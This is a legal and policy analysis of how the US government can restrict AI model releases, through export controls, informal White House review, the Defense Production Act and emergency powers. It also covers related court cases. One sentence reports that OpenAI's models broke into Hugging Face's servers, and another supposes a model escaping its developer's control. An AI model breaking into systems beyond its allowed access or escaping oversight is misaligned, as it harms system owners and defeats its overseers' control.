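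A neighbouring regulation, section 744.6, might have let Commerce avoid the remote access problem. It restricts the "support", including services, that Americans give to foreign military intelligence, so Commerce would not need to prove that anything had been exported. Published accounts of the letter do not list section 744.6 among the grounds Lutnick cited. The section could have justified an order to keep Russian or Chinese military intelligence off the service, but it would be very hard to apply to a Canadian law office.

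### Weights, outputs and access

The arguments get confused because "exporting a model" can refer to three different things. The case for a control depends on which one the government means.

| Target | What the foreigner gets | Fit with current export law | Who would feel a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the model, or direct access to its files | Good | Foreign staff, overseas data centres and foreign buyers of a copy |
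| Outputs | An answer that contains controlled technical information | Plausible, answer by answer | Users who ask for such information |
| Access | The ability to send questions to a model on someone else's server | Weak | Every foreign customer |

Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would stop Anthropic from sending a copy to a data centre abroad without a licence, but would not affect ordinary users. It could also hurt the company's research, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals and a strict control might prevent them from working on the model whose flaws the government wants them to fix.

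The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, under technology category 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Some accounts treat the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe it only as unenforced. Either way, Commerce was not using it when the Amazon report arrived. The rule would not have solved the department's problem, because it covered weights and not customers' access to a running model.

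Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category in the regulations for new technologies. Every developer would then see the same threshold, instead of learning from a private letter that its product had crossed one. The listing would settle whether a model is a controlled item, but not whether using it remotely is an export.

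### A release for Americans only

Even if a court accepted every argument for Commerce, export law would still apply only where a foreign person or a foreign destination is involved. A developer could sell a dangerous model to American citizens and permanent residents inside the United States without exporting anything. The phrase "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's letter does not cover such sales, because in the regulations it means a transfer within a foreign country.

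If Anthropic had verified its customers' identities in advance, it could therefore have kept serving Americans at home on the evening of the June shutdown. It would still have had to block Americans travelling abroad, because the order covered every destination worldwide. A company that fears another such letter now has a good reason to ask its customers for proof of nationality or residence, although many of them would dislike it.

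This limit matters a great deal if the danger is hacking, because an American criminal can attack a hospital in Ohio from an apartment in Florida without exporting anything. Export law also gives Commerce no say over how a developer trains a model or what its American staff do with the model before release. The department could obstruct that work by restricting the company's foreign engineers, but it could not order the rest of the team to stop.

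Published weights are the most serious gap. A developer that publishes its model's weights online can invoke the exception for published software, and the Diffusion Rule did not cover such models either. Commerce could try to narrow the exception, but it would have to act before a model's weights were published, and it would face free speech objections. Under the current regulations, Anthropic could lose control over whom it serves because it kept its weights private, while a competitor that published the weights of an equally capable model might face no export control at all.

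### What a court could review

A company that receives an unlawful order from a federal agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). But in the 2018 act, Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export control functions from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A company therefore cannot use the APA to challenge an export order because Commerce gave no reasons, ignored the evidence or abandoned its earlier advice without explanation.

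A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the Commerce Department acted wholly outside its powers, but the second argument is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company from Xinjiang challenged the department's decision to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the restriction. Under the test it applied, a challenger must show that the agency violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and an ordinary misreading of the law is not enough.

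On an ordinary reading of the regulations, the most convincing argument against the Anthropic order seems to be that remote access is not an export. But the act's definition of an export is open-ended, so a judge might not see a clear violation of the statute. A challenger would do better to start with section 4817, because its text requires officials to identify a technology before they control it and forbids any control on exempt informational materials. Commerce could then rely on the military intelligence regulation, which has neither limit, and it needs only one valid ground for the order to stand.

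Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued over the export order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It told the court that losing the model threatened its survival.

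Legion argued that no statute authorized the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users may well need clear permission from Congress. But only three justices had relied on the doctrine in the tariff case, so a lower court might have hesitated to apply it to an order that officials justified on national security grounds.

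The court never had to decide, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that there was nothing left to decide. That argument has succeeded before in a case about export restrictions. While a company's appeal was pending, the State Department ended its policy of refusing the company's applications to export defence articles. The D.C. Circuit (2007) then dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment.

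Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties but end too quickly for a judge to rule. An 18-day order might be short enough to qualify. Legion would also have needed to show a reasonable expectation that Commerce would cut it off again. It could have cited the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

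## Do companies treat the government's requests as orders?

In the best-documented case, OpenAI treated a White House request as an order. Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, although it disagreed and no law required it to. Much less is known about later releases. No company is publicly known to have released a model over a government objection, but the government does not publish its objections.

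### Thirteen days in preview

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Later that month, the offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

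On 24 June Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The same day Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, used milder language than Altman had, describing the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to *WIRED*'s *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives told reporters that the company sent officials a list and got feedback on it, and that they could not give details of how the White House was approving customers. This suggests that OpenAI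 did more than share the names, and that the choice of customers was not entirely its own.

The government's records suggest that "approving" was the more accurate word. The earliest email about cleared partners that it withheld from Protect Democracy is dated 25 June, the day before the launch. That email may have concerned GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Mythos 5, which returned to selected customers on 26 June. In either case, officials were clearing customers by 25 June.

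During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI opened the model to the public two days later. Altman then told CNBC that his company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not specify them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026).

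### How willing was OpenAI?

Several facts suggest that OpenAI cooperated willingly. It was already working with officials on the release before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, and it had its own safety reasons for moving slowly. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, but acknowledged that tests could not capture every way people might use the model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that human testers still had two weeks of attacks on the model's safeguards to carry out. The preview lasted about two weeks.

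Other facts suggest that OpenAI was under pressure. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, and said the company had been planning an open launch. Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. The company also objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

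OpenAI said it agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests it expected a longer delay if it refused. Lutnick had shown two weeks earlier that he could impose a delay, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was still off the market on the day GPT-5.6 launched.

No public evidence shows that an official threatened OpenAI. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, so officials might well have made the same request even if they had never restricted Anthropic. OpenAI consented, but it might have bargained harder without Anthropic's recent and expensive example of what refusal could lead to.

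### The releases since July

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, also went through a government review. Altman confirmed this to Axios, saying that the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

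Neither man is reported to have said how long the review took. The companies that officials briefed on the new framework in early August did not know how long a review would last, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI did delay Astra, but apparently for its own reasons. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold, which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's servers. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) published with the release on 3 September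 mentions a government review, although Altman and Brockman told journalists about one.

| Model | Release | Known government review | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Limited on 26 June, general on 9 July | Yes | About six weeks from the first preview to general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected organisations first | Yes | Not public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | Not established | Not known |
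| Gemini 4 (Google) | By early December | Not established | Not known |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | By early December | Not established | Not known |

There is little evidence about the models that followed. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September after security worries. It is unclear whether officials had any part in that. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 went to paying customers on the day of its release. There was apparently no restricted preview like the one in June, though officials may have seen the model beforehand.

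No company is known to have released a model over a government objection, and there are at least two possible explanations. Officials may have had few serious objections, as Brockman's account of Astra suggests, or they may have objected in private and the companies gave way. VandeHei's anonymously sourced report that the administration had rejected several models would support the second explanation. If he is right, companies have obeyed requests far more often than the GPT-5.6 case alone suggests.

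### Is this licensing?

Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing because companies wait for the government's approval even though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though it accepts that no single step does. It sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model, and argues that a programme cannot be voluntary while the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests.

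The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar complaint on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch. The paper, from a technology think tank, described the June executive order as having set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main objection was the practical one that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model approved, apparently including the officials approving them.

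The GPT-5.6 case supports both critics. OpenAI had a finished model it wanted to sell but waited until the government was satisfied. The complaint about unknown requirements was also accurate in June, when the framework did not yet exist. Since August, officials have had written rules they can show to participating companies, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules resolve the complaint.

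Anthropic's case is harder to describe as licensing. A licence normally protects its holder from punishment for going ahead. If the government did approve Fable 5 before its release, as a person close to Anthropic told Reuters, that approval did not protect the company. If Sacks was right that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model, the order looks like a punishment for refusing a request, as the Center for American Progress suggests.

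Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was repurposing existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan). That description fits Anthropic's case, in which Lutnick used export control law, better than OpenAI's, in which government officials used no legal power.

The White House rejects this description. When Axios reported the "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is correct as a statement of law, but much less convincing as an account of what happened in June and July. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have approved the model, and OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, according to Smillie. The White House has a better case with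 Astra, because OpenAI had its own reasons for the delay and officials reportedly asked for no changes.

"Chokepoint State," a Just Security essay written before either of these disputes, makes a different criticism, that the largest developers gain from such an arrangement. It argues that the administration governs by controlling access to important goods and technologies, and that companies with good connections in Washington can help decide who gets access while smaller competitors have to catch up. The essay notes that OpenAI released its own policy paper on the day Trump signed the order, and that an OpenAI executive wanted mandatory evaluations for companies that develop advanced systems.

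The events of June fit this theory poorly. Anthropic lost sales of its best public model for more than two weeks, and OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, though it had planned to sell it to everyone. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, whereas the essay had also warned that officials and developers might restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

The theory fits the longer term better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, while officials mostly left smaller companies out of the talks. Altman said in July that he expected the next review to be "much smoother" because his company now understood the process. A newcomer would not have that experience or the same access to Lutnick and Bessent. Large developers therefore seem to lose from sudden restrictions on their own models but may gain from a routine review process that is unfamiliar to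 their rivals. The exemption for open-weight models reduces that advantage because it lets some smaller developers avoid the review.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch, but there is too little evidence since then to call it a settled system. A real licensing system would be easier on companies in one respect, because they would know what to apply for and could rely on the decision.

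### When a request becomes a threat

American courts have long recognised that an official can coerce someone without issuing an order. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to discourage the sale of books it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission sent distributors lists of such books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution for obscenity. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done about the listed books. One large wholesaler stopped selling them and returned its unsold copies.

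The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which distributors were free to ignore. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers. The commission had suppressed the books even though it had no power to ban a book or punish a seller, and the Court held that the scheme violated the Constitution.

The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, allegedly told executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing its legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups such as the NRA. All nine justices let the NRA's lawsuit go ahead. The Court explained that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not threaten legal action to make a private company punish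 or suppress someone else's speech.

Lower courts use four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion: the wording and tone of the request, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The justices found these factors useful in *Vullo*. For GPT-5.6, the results are mixed. The request appears to have been polite, and there is no public evidence that anyone mentioned consequences. The two White House offices that made it cannot regulate OpenAI. But Lutnick can, through export controls, and he was discussing approval of the model with Altman two days before the launch. OpenAI's public complaints show that it disliked the request, but not that it felt threatened. Unless harsher private messages emerge, the case for coercion is weaker here than in the NRA's lawsuit.

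A developer would also have to convince a court that these precedents apply. Both protect speech under the First Amendment, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas to one another. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which people cannot read. The government would also argue that it was worried about hacking, not anyone's opinions, whereas Vullo allegedly acted against the NRA because it supported gun rights.

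A company without a free speech claim would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally lets courts review only "final" agency action. An action is usually final only if it has legal consequences, such as a duty or a penalty, and a request normally has none. The White House's insistence that no permission is required would therefore help the government in court, even if OpenAI had felt unable to refuse.

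### Why nobody sues over a request

OpenAI had little to gain from a lawsuit. A court would probably have taken longer than 13 days to reach a decision, and a suit would have antagonised Lutnick, who could have responded with an export order that courts have little power to review. Cooperating also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim coercion later, because government lawyers could quote Altman's remark that "of course" his company had agreed to the Astra review.

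A company with a strong claim might still win no damages. After the Supreme Court ruled for the NRA, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Federal officials have more protection than state officials like Vullo. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over retaliation for their speech. A company can still ask a judge to forbid further pressure, but it has to show that the pressure is likely to continue or return.

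People outside the company have sometimes brought the case instead. In *Bantam Books*, the wholesaler obeyed the commission and stopped selling certain books, and their publishers sued. When Anthropic obeyed the export order in June, its customer Legion LegalTech went to court. But Legion could point to a formal order, whereas a business that OpenAI left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could have pointed only to the government's request to OpenAI. OpenAI did not name its roughly 20 approved customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), so a business could not easily find out whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

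In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Six justices ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone bring a case. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials. The plaintiffs could not connect particular restrictions on their posts to particular officials, or show that their posts were likely to be restricted again because of government pressure. The Court therefore did not decide whether the alleged pressure was lawful.

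A business excluded from the GPT-5.6 preview would have had better evidence of the government's influence than the *Murthy* plaintiffs had, because OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. But OpenAI had also given its own reasons for a phased release, so the business would still have had to show that it would have got access without the government's involvement. The model would have been on sale to everyone before the business had gathered its evidence.

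Companies do sue when more is at stake and there is a formal decision to challenge. Anthropic, for example, has fought in two courts the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk.

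## Could the Defense Production Act or emergency powers halt a model?

The Defense Production Act and emergency powers probably could not halt a model if both the model and its customers are American. Apart from export control, Congress has given the President several national security powers that might apply to AI, and officials have used or threatened to use some of them on developers. But Congress wrote the laws that grant these powers for other problems, such as a shortage of military supplies or a threat from abroad.

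### A law for getting things made

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The original Act let the government requisition property, though President Truman chose not to use that procedure when he seized the steel mills. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, along with powers over wages, prices, labour disputes and private loans. The government therefore cannot use today's Act to confiscate a model's weights.

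Three parts of the Act survive, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of everyone else's. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains the general provisions, including a power to demand information.

Under Title I of the Act, the President can require a company to accept a defence contract it is capable of carrying out, and to fill that contract before its others. An AI developer short of computing power would have to serve the Pentagon first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says officials regularly use this authority for defence purchases, including software.

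Title I also contains a broader power that courts have barely tested. The President may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence, according to FindLaw's text of the Act. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. The government has hardly used the power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose research Rozenshtein draws on.

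### The threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's Pentagon contract ruled out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, however, Hegseth had directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to drop the restrictions. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Act to make it tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) cites two people with direct knowledge of the meeting for the threat to blacklist the company.

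Amodei did not concede. In a 26 February statement quoted by DW, he wrote that as far as Anthropic knew, its two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that giving Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies" was not why Congress passed the Act (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

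The legal dispute would have depended on whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not normally sell. If the Pentagon only wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the President set the terms. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such version to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

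The Pentagon would have had a weaker case if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The Defense Production Act's regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts come to treat training choices as expression.

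The Pentagon carried out its other threat and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. No order against the company under the Act is publicly known. Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic's technology as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it.

### Could the Act forbid a release?

Hegseth wanted more access to a model, but halting one means reducing access. A priority order can't do that, because it requires the developer to serve one customer first, after which the developer can sell to everyone else.

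An allocation order is more promising. The regulations listed in eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* include rules for such orders. One type, called a directive, can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to switch its facilities to another purpose. Commerce might therefore direct a developer to reserve all the computers that run a new model for people defending government networks. The public would lose access to the model while the directive lasted.

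But the same regulations make such a directive hard to defend. They allow allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs, or when relying on those orders would severely disrupt the supply of goods and services to the wider economy. They forbid officials to use allocation to ration goods or services at the retail level. They also forbid any order that makes a company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market, which an order against one developer's best model would probably do.

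The Act itself has a similar limit. Under the U.S. Code, the President may not use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in that market. The text applies this condition only to control of civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on Title I as a whole.

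Government lawyers might argue that remote access to a model is a service and not a "material", so the President would not need to make these findings. But the regulations cover services too, so Commerce would have to rewrite them for this argument to work. Commerce would then be using a law about shortages against a model that officials consider too dangerous for the public, not one they fear the Army will be unable to get. A finished model cannot run out, because copying its weights does not use them up, although computing power can.

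The Pentagon could try to achieve the same result by placing a priority order for nearly all of a model's capacity, which would leave little for other customers. But it would have to pay for that capacity, and the developer could rent more computers and resume sales. A court might also ask whether the military had any use for what it was buying.

### Paying companies to produce

Title III, the part of the Act that recent administrations have used most visibly, lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies whose products the country needs for its defence. In October 2026, for example, Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Two weeks later, Jeyaretnam reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to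 Boost Oil Production* (2026) that Trump had formally declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defence.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included about $30.4 billion for activities under the Act. That money might help pay for chips, power supplies or software that repairs security flaws. But it cannot stop a model's release, because a company can refuse the money.

### The 10²⁶ reporting rule

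President Biden used Title VII in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the weights, and the results of their red-teaming (tests in which people attack a model to expose its flaws). Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Commerce set a different threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach that total. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

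Commerce began collecting information from developers in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted one when Trump returned to office. On his first day, Trump rescinded the instruction on which the reporting depended, in what the Congressional Research Service identifies as Executive Order 14148. The rescission did not change Title VII, so a president could revive the reporting duty with a new order while the Act is in force.

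Biden's order gave no one the power to halt a model. A developer could have reported alarming test results one day and released the model the next. But the reports would have filled two gaps in the current notice period. They were compulsory, and they covered training, so officials would have learned about a powerful model even if its developer planned to use it only internally.

Republicans called the reporting rule "overreach", and they had a reasonable legal argument. Title VII helps the government find out whether industry can meet defence needs, and the results of a commercial model's safety tests are only loosely related to that. No court ruled on the question. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of Title VII makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, though this would not make every demand under Title I lawful.

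### In force until 11 December 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

A stopgap spending law extended the Defense Production Act to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record (2026)). Trump signed it on 2 September (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026)). The law also extended, to the same date, the liability protection on which GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, appears to depend.

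A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Act's main powers to 2031. A committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill as of August. The President can currently use the Title I power over priorities whenever he considers it necessary for national defence. The bill would restrict that power to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Carrying out a threat like Hegseth's would then require such a declaration.

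Four sections of the Act do not expire. One of them lets companies, under government supervision, make voluntary agreements with one another to help provide for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. Rival developers might conceivably use this section to delay their releases together, which antitrust law could otherwise make risky, though no company would have to join.

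### Emergency powers need a foreign threat

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) looks better suited to halting a model because it lets the President prohibit transactions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then block or forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

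Foreign hackers with access to an American model might well count as such a threat. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and later presidents renewed it. Biden relied on that emergency in 2023 for another part of Executive Order 14110. According to the Center for American Progress, the order's two main regulations applied to AI companies and cloud companies. The cloud provision required Commerce to make American providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but did not finish it before Trump rescinded the order.

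IEEPA is much harder to apply to a danger that begins inside the United States. If the concern is that American criminals will misuse a model, or that the model will escape its developer's control, the President would struggle to identify a foreign source.

IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest also limits its use against a model. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. The government could probably use IEEPA to make a developer cut off customers in Russia, and might try to extend such an order to all foreigners. But an American who buys access from an American company is not dealing in foreign property. Government lawyers could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, but that reasoning would let the President control almost any large publicly traded company.

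The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 would make that argument risky. Six justices refused to read a power to tax into the word "regulate", so a court would probably be just as wary of reading a general power over American products into the words "any interest". The ruling is less helpful to a developer that wants to keep its foreign customers, because IEEPA, though it does not mention tariffs, does let the President "prevent or prohibit" dealings that involve foreign property.

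### Books, films and chatbots

Even when there is a real foreign threat, IEEPA does not let the President regulate "informational materials", directly or indirectly. Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and broadened its wording in 1994 to cover materials in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds.

The exemption has stopped one attempt to ban a digital product. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to prohibit dealings with the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, and Commerce ordered app stores to stop offering it. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions that autumn, finding that the government was probably regulating informational materials indirectly, because people use TikTok to exchange videos and other content. Congress later passed a statute aimed at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

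An AI developer could argue that a chatbot also delivers text, images and code. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech made an argument about informational materials in its June lawsuit over the export order. The government has a good reply in Treasury's sanctions regulations, which limit the exemption to materials that already exist in full at the time of the transaction. A chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it. Treasury's reading therefore distinguishes a chatbot from a library of finished videos, though courts are not bound to accept it.

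A developer that publishes its model's weights would avoid that difficulty, because the weights exist before anyone downloads them. It would instead have to explain why a file of numbers that no one can read is "informational". Neither developer can be sure of winning, but the TikTok cases suggest that a judge might suspend a ban while deciding the question.

### Rules for foreign technology

Trump used IEEPA in 2019 to issue Executive Order 13873, on foreign threats to the country's information and communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Secretary block transactions involving technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the technology poses an unacceptable risk. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department used this power against Kaspersky in 2024.

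Harvard Law Review explains that the order was a poor basis for the June action against Anthropic, because it deals with technology coming into the United States and Anthropic is not a foreign adversary. The order does fit Chinese models such as DeepSeek's or Moonshot's Kimi. Commerce could try to stop American cloud companies from offering them, and perhaps stop American firms from selling products built on them.

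Such a ban would work best against a commercial service, because Commerce could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The Berman Amendment would also apply, because the order rests on IEEPA. Commerce normally gives the companies involved a chance to respond before a final decision, so it could not act as fast as it did with its letter to Anthropic.

### Secrecy laws

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can ask the Patent Office to order that an invention be kept secret if publishing it would harm national security. The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts and can go to prison for disclosing the invention. In 1978 the NSA prompted a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The government withdrew the order within weeks, after protests.

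In AI, officials could use this act to impose a secrecy order on a new training method, a chip design or a technique for breaking codes, if the inventor described it in a patent application. The act would rarely affect a model's weights, because developers guard them as trade secrets and have no reason to submit them to the Patent Office.

The Atomic Energy Act controls "restricted data", which is information about nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. The controls apply from the moment the information exists, whether or not anyone has filed an application. A model's answer could therefore contain restricted data even if its developer never had access to a classified document, and the government could ask a court to forbid the disclosure.

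A judge would probably look for a narrower remedy than withdrawing the whole model. In 2025 Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency announced a classifier that identifies dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, so a developer can block answers in those conversations and keep serving other users. The 1979 case against *The Progressive* is also weak support for a broad order, because the government dropped it after other publications printed similar information and no appeals court ruled on it.

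Some researchers want to extend nuclear-style secrecy to AI research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for this but say that Congress would have to pass a new law. The government would then have to convince courts that particular research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect restrictions on releasing models to survive legal challenges more easily than restrictions on publishing research, partly because they think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights.

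The table compares what each law would let the government do about a release.

| Law or order | Trigger | Target | Power to halt a release | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | A defence need; for allocation, usually a shortage | Companies able to supply the government | Doubtful | A dangerous model is not a scarce one |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | A shortfall in something the country needs for defence | Companies that accept funding | None | A company can decline the money |
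| Defense Production Act, Title VII | A need for information about industry | Companies that hold the information | None | Safety tests have only a loose link to defence production |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Possibly for foreign customers; very doubtful for Americans | The Berman Amendment |
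| Executive Order 13873 | An unacceptable risk from an adversary's technology | Products from countries such as China | Possibly for a Chinese model; no for an American one | The Berman Amendment; copies already downloaded |
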